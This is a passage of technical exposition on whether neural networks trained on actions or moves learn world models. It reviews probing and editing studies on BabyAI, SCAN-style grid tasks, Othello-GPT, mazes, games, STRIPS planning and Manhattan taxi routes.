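Without instructions, the agent's position could still be read from the blindfolded model 88.1% of the time, but accuracy for colours across the grid fell to 21.4%, close to the 19.7% of an untrained network. Knowing the agent's position helps the network predict a move whether or not it knows the goal, while colour helps only if the instruction mentions it. Yun and colleagues conclude that language instructions are essential for these representations to emerge. The results support that for colour, but much less for position.

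The expert takes fairly predictable routes, so a network could estimate roughly where the agent was from the target and the number of steps taken, without adding up its moves. In this experiment the network gets no instruction and is therefore without the target, which makes the probe's 88.1% harder to explain this way. Probing the network on runs that stray from the expert's usual routes would be a more direct test.

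In a smaller experiment, every run began from the same layout, and the model learned from 10,000 action sequences without layouts or instructions. The probe found the agent's cell 44.0% of the time, compared with 12.1% for guessing the starting cell. Adding instructions raised this only to 46.2%. The model thus learned something about position from actions alone, though far less than the model trained on a million demonstrations with layouts. The two experiments differ in the amount of data and in the inputs, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

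### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

The probes were small two-layer networks, so they could do some of the computation themselves. The same kind of probe found the agent's cell from the untrained network's activity only 10.2% of the time, but this is only a partial control, because an untrained network may scramble its inputs too badly for any small probe to use them. A stricter baseline would give the probe the opening layout and the list of actions directly. If that probe still failed, the trained network must have computed the agent's position.

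A bigger gap is that Yun and colleagues did not intervene on the encoded position, unlike researchers who have intervened on the board encoded in the Othello network. The blindfolded model succeeds at reaching varied targets in varied rooms, which would be hard without some record of where the agent is, so it probably uses one. But that record might not be the one the probe reads, for instance if the network holds the same information in several forms.

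### Commands with withheld words and longer answers

Yun and colleagues withheld objects and places from training, but the instructions in GoToLocal all have much the same form. Older tests withhold combinations of words, or require longer action sequences than any in training.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the first of these, SCAN, in 2018. It has no environment. A network reads a command such as "walk twice and turn left" and must write out the actions, here walk, walk, turn left. Lake and Baroni divided the same commands into training and test sets in several ways:

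- At random, so that the test commands resemble the training commands.
- By verb. In training, "jump" appears only on its own, while other verbs appear in longer phrases such as "run twice". The test asks for commands such as "jump twice".
- By length. Training covers commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test covers those that need 24 to 48.

The recurrent networks got almost every command right in the random test, but at most about a fifth in the length test and almost none in the test with "jump". A network that had learned what "twice" does to any verb would have got "jump twice" right.

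SCAN can't test whether a model connects words to its surroundings, so in 2020 Laura Ruis and colleagues built gSCAN, which pairs similar commands with a grid. A model receives a command and a grid containing an agent and several objects, then writes out the whole sequence of actions without seeing the grid again, which makes the task similar to blindfolded navigation. ReaSCAN, released in 2021, uses a six-by-six grid and describes the target by its relation to other objects, such as a blue circle that shares its row with a small green square.

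In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) trained a transformer called GroCoT on these tasks. The table shows its accuracy and that of two earlier models on three of ReaSCAN's seven held-out tests.

| Withheld from training | Recurrent model | Earlier transformer | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares as the target | 14.7% | 58.9% | 93.1% |
| A further condition added to the description with "and" | 49.7% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
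| A condition nested inside another condition | 25.7% | 25.5% | 27.3% |

GroCoT averaged 82.2% across all seven tests, compared with 69.9% for the earlier transformer. The improvement came from modest changes to the model, which treats each grid cell as a separate input labelled with its row and column, and processes the words and the grid separately between the steps that combine them.

A third change fixed a flaw in the data. When an object lay in the top left corner of a box, ReaSCAN encoded that cell as the sum of the codes for the object and the box. A blue circle in the corner of a red box therefore had the same colour code as a red circle in the corner of a blue box, and no model could tell them apart. Giving the box its own part of the code raised accuracy on one of the affected tests from 72.7% to 86.0%.

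### A failure with two reasonable readings

Sikarwar and colleagues attribute the failure on the test with nested conditions to a gap in the training commands rather than a plain failure to generalise. One test command sends the agent to a red square that shares its row with a blue cylinder "that is in the same column as a green circle". Here "that is" introduces the second condition, which applies to the blue cylinder. In the training commands with two conditions, "and" always introduces the second condition, and both conditions apply to the target.

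Suppose the grid has two red squares, each in the same row as a blue cylinder. The first square is also in the same column as a green circle. The second square isn't, but the blue cylinder in its row is. The test command refers to the second square, but it would refer to the first if "that is" worked like "and".

The demonstrations never show that the connectors "that is" and "and" differ. When Sikarwar and colleagues replaced the second "that is" with "and" in every test command, the model's answers stayed the same 93% of the time. Its interpretation of the commands fitted all its training demonstrations, much as the corner rule fits all the demonstrations in the grey-key room.

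They then built a fairer test. The new training set included nested conditions, and the test nested them one level deeper than anything in training. Their best model reached 85.6%, so the transformer could extend the pattern once the demonstrations included examples of it.

This matters for the sceptical argument because a model can fail on held-out cases for two reasons. It may have learned a shortcut even though the demonstrations favoured the intended rule, or the demonstrations may not have favoured that rule at all. In the second case, different demonstrations might help, but a better architecture won't reliably do so.

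### Finding the target and getting there

A policy needs to identify the object the command describes and then produce the actions that lead to it. Sikarwar and colleagues tested the first step separately by training a linear probe on the part of the network that reads the command and the grid, to pick the target's cell out of 36. Across the held-out tests, the probe's accuracy rose and fell with the full model's. When the full model got an example wrong, the probe also picked the wrong cell 88.3% of the time on average.

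They also trained a version whose commands ended with the number of the target's cell. It got 99.9% of the answers right in every held-out test, including the nested one, so almost all the difficulty in ReaSCAN lay in finding the target.

It would be a mistake to conclude that transformers of this kind had no trouble producing routes. All of ReaSCAN's held-out tests change the description or the objects, so the routes themselves remain familiar. Three tests in gSCAN do require unfamiliar action sequences:

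- The target lies to the south-west of the agent. In training the agent walks both south and west, but never needs to do both in one run.
- The command includes "cautiously", which requires the agent to look both ways before each step, and which training demonstrates very rarely.
- The command combines "pull" with "while spinning", although training only ever pairs spinning with other verbs.

GroCoT failed all three, even though it scored close to the maximum on most of gSCAN's other tests. In BabyAI, the expert did enter the withheld quarter to reach some objects, so the policy only had to combine a familiar destination with a different name. In gSCAN's south-west test, by contrast, the agent never travels south-west to any object during training. A model that had learned how each move changes the agent's position could still find such a route by combining familiar moves. GroCoT's failure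 suggests that it had instead learned what routes usually look like, although it could find most targets.

These were small networks trained from scratch, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues had a pretrained language model break each SCAN command into simpler ones and solve those in order. With 14 worked examples in its prompt, the model got at least 99% of the commands right, even in the length test. Writing out intermediate results had also helped the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on automata. Also in 2022, a preliminary check by Sikarwar and colleagues found that two early pretrained models, GPT-3 and Codex, still fell short on the grid tasks.

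### How a small transformer finds a new combination

GroCoT succeeded with red squares, a kind of target it had never had to find before. It is too complicated to analyse completely, so Sikarwar and colleagues studied how a network can do this with a simpler task called RefEx. The network reads a description such as "red cylinder" and picks the matching cell, without having to produce any actions. A transformer with a single attention layer was enough to solve this task.

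For each cell $i$ the network computes a score, which is approximately

$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

Here $C$ is the set of words in the description. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is how strongly cell $i$ draws on word $j$, and $s_j$ is how much that word adds to the score. The 2 is the same for every cell, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Training makes the product $\alpha_{ij}s_j$ large when the word matches the object in the cell and small when it doesn't. For the description "red cylinder":

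1. A cell with a red cylinder matches both words, so it gets two large contributions.
2. A cell with a blue cylinder or a red circle matches one word and gets one.
3. A cell with a green square matches neither.

The network picks the cell with the highest score. It compares colour and shape separately, so a new pairing of the two needs no new computation. If it has learned to match "green" from green circles and "square" from red squares, it can find a green square.

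The network scored 100% on held-out combinations in this task. It reached that score for green squares, which had never been targets, only after Sikarwar and colleagues changed the mix of training examples, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee this solution. They also set the attention weights by hand, following the same scheme, and the network with these weights made no errors. This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a probe gives, because it explains how the network gets from the words to the chosen cell.

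The network had a considerable advantage, though, because its input listed each object's colour and shape separately. A policy that has to learn colour and shape from the pixels of a robot's camera image may never separate them. The robot policy that Emukpere and colleagues trained had tied each object's name to a few places, the kind of link that separate matching would avoid.

### Random tests and held-out combinations

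A random test draws on the same mixture of situations as the training data, so a correlation that holds in training usually holds in the test too. In the grey-key room, the corner rule would get a perfect score on a random test of any size.

A version of gSCAN that describes targets by their spatial relations to other objects shows how much this can hide. Sikarwar and colleagues report results for both kinds of test:

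| Model | Random test | Average of five held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | 86.5% | 58.9% |
| Earlier transformer | 94.7% | 63.5% |
| GroCoT | 99.9% | 98.8% |

The two transformers score about five points apart on the random test, where both could reasonably be called good, but 35 points apart on new combinations.

In a similar case from RefEx, some descriptions mention two objects, such as a green square that is the same size as a red cylinder. A network has to find the cylinder first and then use its size to find the square. A transformer with one attention layer got 78.8% of these right in a random test, but only 32% and 34% in two held-out tests. With two layers, it got about 99% in all three. Probably each layer can resolve one description, so a single layer had to rely on partial rules that often worked for familiar combinations.

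*Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering through Computational Primitives (2026)*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that large language models often learn heuristics that meet a task's minimum requirements, which may be much simpler than they appear. Withholding combinations from training raises that minimum, because a rule tied to the familiar combinations is no longer enough.

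How far a held-out combination raises the minimum depends on the combination. A policy that has memorised each kind of object as a unit will fail on new pairings of colour and shape, but those pairings don't test whether it can track its own position. New directions test the routes, and a policy could pass while misreading the command in some other way. The separate results are therefore more useful than their average. The recurrent model averaged 58.9%, but it scored 86.1% on one held-out test and 5.5% on another.

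## Looking inside models trained only on moves

Yun and colleagues read the agent's position with a probe but never edited it. Li and colleagues had already both read and edited a board position in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello. Three claims about such networks need separate evidence:

- A probe can decode the state from the network's activity.
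- The decoded representation affects the network's output.
- What the network has learned is enough for tasks outside its training.

Experiments on Othello-GPT give good evidence that the board state can be decoded from the model's activations and that this internal representation affects the model's output. The best evidence about how models handle new tasks comes from later work on planning.

### Training on lists of moves

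In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc then changes colour. Suppose there is a black disc on A4 and white discs on B4 and C4. If Black plays D4, the discs on B4 and C4 turn black, but the game record lists only "D4" for that move. A later move may turn them white again, so the move that placed a disc doesn't determine its current colour.

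Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares in Othello its own token (the other four are full from the start) and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Neither version received the rules, the board or the information that the squares form a grid.

The network learns to imitate play, but it receives only the moves so far, not the board. In the random games the demonstrator has no strategy, so the best prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal moves. To make that prediction, the network has to determine which moves are legal, which depends on the current colours of the discs.

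On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random play was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. For the network trained on championship games, the rate was 5.17%. Its training data covered less of what the rules allow, because it had far fewer games to learn from and strong players avoid many legal moves.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network was replaying games. They removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which cut a quarter of the game tree. They then trained a new network on 20 million other games. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%.

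That rules out replay of whole games. It is weaker evidence against other shortcuts, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and small arrangements of discs that occur after C5 can also occur after other openings. A network with separate rules for many small arrangements could also pass this test.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% it got wrong on an untrained network. A two-layer probe got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

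*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, however, that such a probe might have worked out the board itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by relabelling the squares. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

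A little arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much. For a square with a disc on it, let $r$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. If $c$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, then

$$c = r \times p$$

No weighted sum of $r$ and $p$ equals their product, so a linear probe for black and white can fail even if the network encodes both $r$ and $p$ perfectly. Such a probe can still separate empty squares from full ones and get about half the colours right by chance. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so its accuracy would be roughly $53 + 47/2 \approx 76\%$, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured for linear probes with black and white labels.

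The "mine" and "yours" coding suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information from one move to another, draw only on every other move, as this coding would require.

The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

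### What to compare a probe's score with

Even an accuracy of 99.6% means little without a baseline. Always guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8%, but a probe could beat that even if the network had no model of the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a stricter baseline, which predicts each square from summaries of the moves without simulating any flips. The fullest summary records which player, if any, has played on the square and how many moves ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Only accuracy above this baseline can count as evidence that the network computes flips.

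Another control is a second network trained on shuffled games. An untrained network is a limited control because it hasn't learned even simple statistics, such as which moves tend to occur together. Shuffling the moves within each game preserves which squares the players used but destroys the order, while shuffling across the whole dataset preserves only how common each move is. If a probe reads the state about as well from a network trained on shuffled games as from the original network, the probe's score reflects these simpler statistics, because the shuffled games contain no sequence of states to track.

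A small experiment from 2026 applied both kinds of shuffling to several types of sequence. For aircraft, the encoded phase of flight (climb, cruise or descent) affected the network's predictions, but about two-thirds of the effect remained when the training data had been shuffled within flights, so most of it didn't depend on the order of events.

Experiments with routes through London, Manhattan and Boston showed that even a comparison with a network trained on shuffled data can mislead. A probe recovered the traveller's part of the city from a network trained on real routes and almost nothing from one trained on fully shuffled routes. This difference does not establish that the first network tracked the traveller, because most of the effect on the predictions was already present in its codes for individual places, before it combined them into a route. Nearby places occur in the same routes,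 so training can give them similar codes even if the network does not track movement.

In the same experiment, a probe on a maze-solving network identified the starting cell 20% of the time late in the route, compared with 5% for an untrained network. The next step depends only on the current cell and the goal, so networks can evidently carry information that the task doesn't require.

### Editing the board

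Li and colleagues changed the encoded board one square at a time. They took the activity $x$ at the latest move and adjusted it in small steps until the probe's reading matched the altered board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $L$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They edited a middle layer and every layer after it. An edit to a single layer tended not to last, since the next layer partly restored the original board using information from the unedited moves.

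They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed five moves, they took the network's top five predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus any legal moves left out. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit, adding the probe's fixed direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activity.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
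|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a square, giving a board that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the most informative because no training game led to them, so the network can't have stored which moves follow. It must have computed the legal moves from the encoded squares.

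However, these tests check only the next move, so they don't show whether the network would correctly update the altered board over a series of later moves.

If the encoded board is abstract, it also shouldn't depend on what the moves are called. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this by training one network on two versions of Othello with the same rules, but with the names of the squares scrambled in one. The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation of the activity space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way.

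The researchers also fed the network ordinary games and rotated its activity partway through. The network then predicted the correct scrambled moves almost perfectly when they rotated any layer except the last. It had therefore learned the same structure for both versions of the game. But because the two versions' directions were so different before the rotation, the network may have held two separate board representations with the same structure instead of one shared representation.

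The overlap was more direct for versions with different rules. In one, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them, and a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board nearly as well as a probe trained on that version.

### One board model or many local rules

The edits show that the network uses an encoded board, but not how it computes that board or works out legal moves from it. In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that the network probably does both with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

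One rule Lin and colleagues found is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The researchers also saw the encoded contents of squares change back and forth between layers, as would happen if the model were adding up the effects of many unreliable rules.

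They found similar rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. Individual neurons in three of the network's later layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on.

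Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the midpoint of the game, the network often had the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This was true even when they required only the squares that made those moves legal. The result doesn't fit a single procedure of computing the board and then finding the legal moves. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board in late positions cut the average errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network still used the board at that stage. It apparently uses both methods together.

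The heuristics reading is easy to overstate, because these rules respond to what is on the board, whereas the corner rule in the grey-key room ignores where the key is. A complete set of rules covering every square and direction would be a correct but long account of Othello. The reading challenges the idea that the network has found a short general procedure. It also predicts that the network's rare errors will occur in unusual positions that no rule covers well, and Lin and colleagues proposed checking this.

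Commenters on the report questioned whether a transformer of this size could do much better. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time. It also can't compute the current board from the finished board of an earlier move, because by the layer where the earlier board is finished, the current one is nearly finished too, so it has to work from partial results. Even an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a machine ran them all at once. On this view, it is better to ask whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. Liu and colleagues' shallow solutions for automata similarly illustrate that a network can compute the right state without stepping through every update.

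Later work partly supports both sides. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The network still predicted legal moves accurately after the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the neurons.

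They also deleted only the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square legal. With squares near the centre excluded, the square's probability fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without them. More than half of that layer's neurons still lack a compact rule.

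*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, suggests a less local mechanism. Attention layers appear to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, so the network can reuse earlier results. The write-up also tests and rejects a theory of how neurons compute which discs flip, and describes its findings as possible "mild evidence" against the heuristics reading.

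A network trained only on moves most likely combines an encoded board that affects the moves it predicts, many local rules that build and use that board, and some computation that nobody has explained. The combination may not be fully consistent, since an Othello network can do well on probes and still make different predictions after two move sequences that lead to the same board.

### Mazes, checkers and poker

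Other tasks more clearly separate the information that can be decoded from a model from the information it uses. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that receive a written list of which cells connect and then produce a path. They found internal features for individual connections and showed that changing these features affects the output, although switching a connection on worked better than switching one off. Because the input already lists the connections, the evidence that the model uses these features comes from the interventions, not from decoding alone.

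The networks could also handle mazes with more connections than any in training when the researchers switched on the extra connections internally. They failed when given the same mazes as written lists. This suggests that they had trouble reading the longer input, not using the map.

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained transformers to predict records of checkers games one character at a time. Their largest network, trained on about 22,000 human games, learned to generate almost entirely legal games. A linear probe read the board from it with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for an untrained network at the same layer.

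A network of the same size trained on 16 million random games produced very few legal moves, yet a probe decoded the board state from it with up to 87.2% accuracy. The legality test was strict, because one wrong character invalidated the rest of a game. Even so, the probe was slightly more accurate on this network than on the one that produced more legal moves. Researchers have also found probe accuracy and move prediction to be nearly independent in chess models. Joshi and colleagues did not edit the networks, so their results support only the claim that the board state can be decoded.

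Poker adds hidden information. Two different deals can produce exactly the same visible history, so the best a network can do is assign probabilities to the possible states. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, write the ideal prediction as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, h_t)\, p(z \mid h_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next token, $h_t$ is the history and $z$ is the hidden state. In Othello the moves determine the board, so $p(z \mid h_t)$ gives all the probability to one board. In poker it spreads over the cards that the other players might hold.

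Kamel and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network on more than two million simulated six-player poker hands. A two-layer probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe reached about 80%. Another two-layer probe estimated the player's chance of winning when the other players' cards are unknown, and its estimates correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulations.

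This is modest evidence of beliefs about hidden cards. Both kinds of information were easiest to read in the earliest layers, where the network has done little processing, so the two-layer probes may have worked out much of the answer from the visible cards. The correlation with the chance of winning also doesn't require the network to assign probabilities to particular hidden hands, because strong visible cards win more often whatever the opponents hold.

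Training a network on the correct state doesn't guarantee robust tracking either. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on ten million human chess games to output the full position after every move. Accuracy on new human games largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters. On games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths, architectures still performed differently at about 40 million. Both tests use the same rules, but human games contain familiar openings and likely arrangements of pieces, which a network can rely on instead of tracking the position exactly.

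### Learning planning rules from valid and invalid actions

A model of the environment should help with goals that never came up in training. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2026) tested this in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, using settings whose rules they knew exactly.

STRIPS is a standard notation for planning problems. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and lists of facts that it makes true or false. Stacking block A on block B, for instance, requires that the gripper is holding A and that nothing is on B. Afterwards A is on B, the gripper is empty, A is clear and B is not. For any action $a$ whose preconditions hold, the new state is

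$$s' = (s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)) \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{add}(a)$ and $\mathrm{del}(a)$ are the facts that the action makes true and false. Núñez-Molina and colleagues used five kinds of problem: stacking blocks, carrying cars by ferry, sliding numbered tiles, crossing a grid maze and delivering packages.

For each problem, a transformer read a list of actions and predicted whether each one was possible at that point. The lists came from random walks, and about half of the attempted actions in training were impossible and labelled as such. Tokens at the start of a list gave the facts that were true initially. Tokens at the end represented particular facts, and the transformer predicted whether each was now true, again with the correct answers as labels. The transformer received no information about the states in between.

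This differs from plain imitation because the labels show whether an action is possible, whereas an action missing from a demonstration may have been impossible or merely a bad idea. The final questions also reveal part or all of the last state, and there is no expert whose favourite routes the network could copy. Othello-GPT's random games come closer to this than expert demonstrations do, because a move that never occurs in a given kind of position over millions of games is probably illegal.

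#### Attention to the most recent change

To tell whether a fact is true, it's enough to find the latest action that changed it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues therefore used *stick-breaking attention*, which favours recent matches. Let $S(i,j)$, between 0 and 1, be how well an earlier action $j$ matches what the network is looking for at action $i$. The weight on action $j$ is

$$S'(i,j) = S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - S(i,k)\bigr)$$

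Each later match reduces the weight left for earlier ones. Take the following actions:

1. Stack A on B.
2. Lift A off B.
3. Put A down.
4. Pick up C.
5. Stack C on B.

The last action requires B to be clear. Only actions 1 and 2 changed whether B was clear, so suppose each has a score of 0.9 and the others have 0. Action 2 gets a weight of 0.9, while action 1 gets $0.9 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.09$. Nearly all the attention therefore goes to action 2, which cleared B, and the network can identify stacking C on B as possible.

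Standard attention has no such bias. If two actions match equally well, it gives them equal weight unless the network has learned to use their positions in the list. That may explain why it failed on longer lists, where many more actions can match and some positions are later than any in training.

The networks were trained on lists of up to 50 attempted actions and tested on lists of up to 200, except in the maze, where the limits were 200 and 400. For the larger version of each problem, the table gives the share of test lists in which the network classified every action correctly. Sinusoidal and rotary are two common ways of encoding position. All the networks scored at least 99.4% on the training lists.

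| Problem | Stick-breaking | Standard, sinusoidal | Standard, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 99.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ferry | 99.9% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Sliding tiles | 99.7% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Maze | 95.8% | 51.0% | 57.8% |
| Deliveries | 98.7% | 28.1% | 41.2% |

One mistake anywhere makes a whole list count as wrong, so the standard networks may still have judged most individual actions correctly.

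#### From the network to a planner

Núñez-Molina and colleagues next turned each network's predictions into explicit rules. After every action in a list, they used the network to predict whether each fact was true, which gave them an estimated state before and after each action. A fact became a precondition of an action if it was true before at least 95% of that action's occurrences. For each fact, the most common change became the action's effect on it. They then gave the rules to an ordinary planning program, along with starting states and goals that had not appeared in training.

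With rules extracted from the short training lists, the planner solved every test problem in four of the five settings and 98% of the mazes, whether the rules came from the stick-breaking network or the standard transformers. With rules extracted from the longer lists, it still solved 93% of the mazes and every problem in the other four settings using the stick-breaking network's rules, but only between 0% and 32% of the problems using the standard transformers' rules.

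A network can therefore fail on long sequences even though the correct rules can be extracted from its answers on short ones. The extraction works because each rule depends only on the states just before and after one action, and the planner can then apply the rules any number of times. Correct rules may also be recoverable from a blindfolded policy that succeeds at six moves and fails at eight.

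This is the most direct evidence in these studies that what a network learned is enough for new tasks, but the network had a lot of help. The researchers gave it the complete list of facts to ask about, and a separate program did the planning, so the network itself never chose actions to reach a goal. The extraction also used only the network's answers, so it doesn't identify an internal representation the way the Othello edits do.

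Núñez-Molina and colleagues also built a *STRIPS transformer*, which has the notation built into it. Each attention head handles one fact, and the network's adjustable numbers encode which actions require or change that fact, so its rules can be read from those numbers. They proved that with the right numbers it classifies every list correctly, but it was harder to train. With eight blocks and varied starting states, it classified only 54% of the training lists correctly on average, and the planner solved 53% of the problems with its rules, compared with 100% on both measures for the stick-breaking network. In the larger maze, the planner solved none of the problems with its rules.

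## Testing the output: same place, different history

Researchers can also look for a model of the state without examining the network's internals, by comparing the network's predictions after different histories. The simplest test is to count how many predicted moves are legal, but a model with no information about the state can score almost perfectly.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for $n$ discs. They play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room.

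Now take a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the players have done. With $n = 1000$, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full at only one of 1,001 possible heights. The share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In all of these states, every move the model can make is legal, so it predicts legal moves more than 99% of the time without any record of the board.

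Vafa and colleagues proved that a model whose possible next moves are exactly the legal ones after every history can produce every legal sequence and no others. But a model that is almost perfect at predicting the next move may be far from doing so.

### Continuations that separate two states

The remedy comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. In an automaton with no redundant states, any two states can be distinguished by at least one sequence of actions that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Suppose two otherwise identical boards have 997 and 998 discs in column 3. One or two more discs in that column are legal on both boards, but a third is legal only on the first. Telling these boards apart therefore requires testing sequences of at least three moves.

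To measure this, let $L^W(q)$ be the set of action sequences that are legal from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set that model $m$ accepts after history $s$. Networks give every action some probability, so acceptance needs a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues counted a sequence as accepted if the model gave each of its actions a probability above 0.01.

The *compression test* takes two histories, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to the same state. The pair passes if the model accepts nothing after the first that it rejects after the second:

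$$L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2) = \varnothing$$

There are too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 from the model after $s_1$. The pair failed if the model rejected any of them after $s_2$.

The *distinction test* takes histories that lead to different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B^W$ be the shortest sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B^m$ the shortest that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The test has two scores:

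$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The Connect-4 model above accepts everything after every history, so it passes every compression test but has a recall of 0.

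### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the start and the destination, then lists the turns as compass directions. The task resembles blindfolded navigation in BabyAI, except that the network is never given the layout and has to learn it from the routes.

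There were three training sets:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between its two points.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes, each the shortest after the researchers had added random delays to the streets.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes made of random turns.

The table gives each network's results. The probe reads the current intersection from the network's last layer.

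| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network also planned routes well, with 97% of its routes between new pairs of points being the shortest possible. Yet when two histories led to the same intersection with the same destination, it usually accepted some continuation after one history that it rejected after the other. The random-walk network separated different places almost perfectly, but it failed half the compression tests. It scored 100% on compression when the test looked only one turn ahead, so that test alone would have missed the problem.

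Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each network's routes, adding a street whenever the network took a turn that doesn't exist. Even the random-walk network's map had flyovers and streets that pointed in impossible directions. They then inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

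### Detours

In a more practical test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left the destination reachable. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
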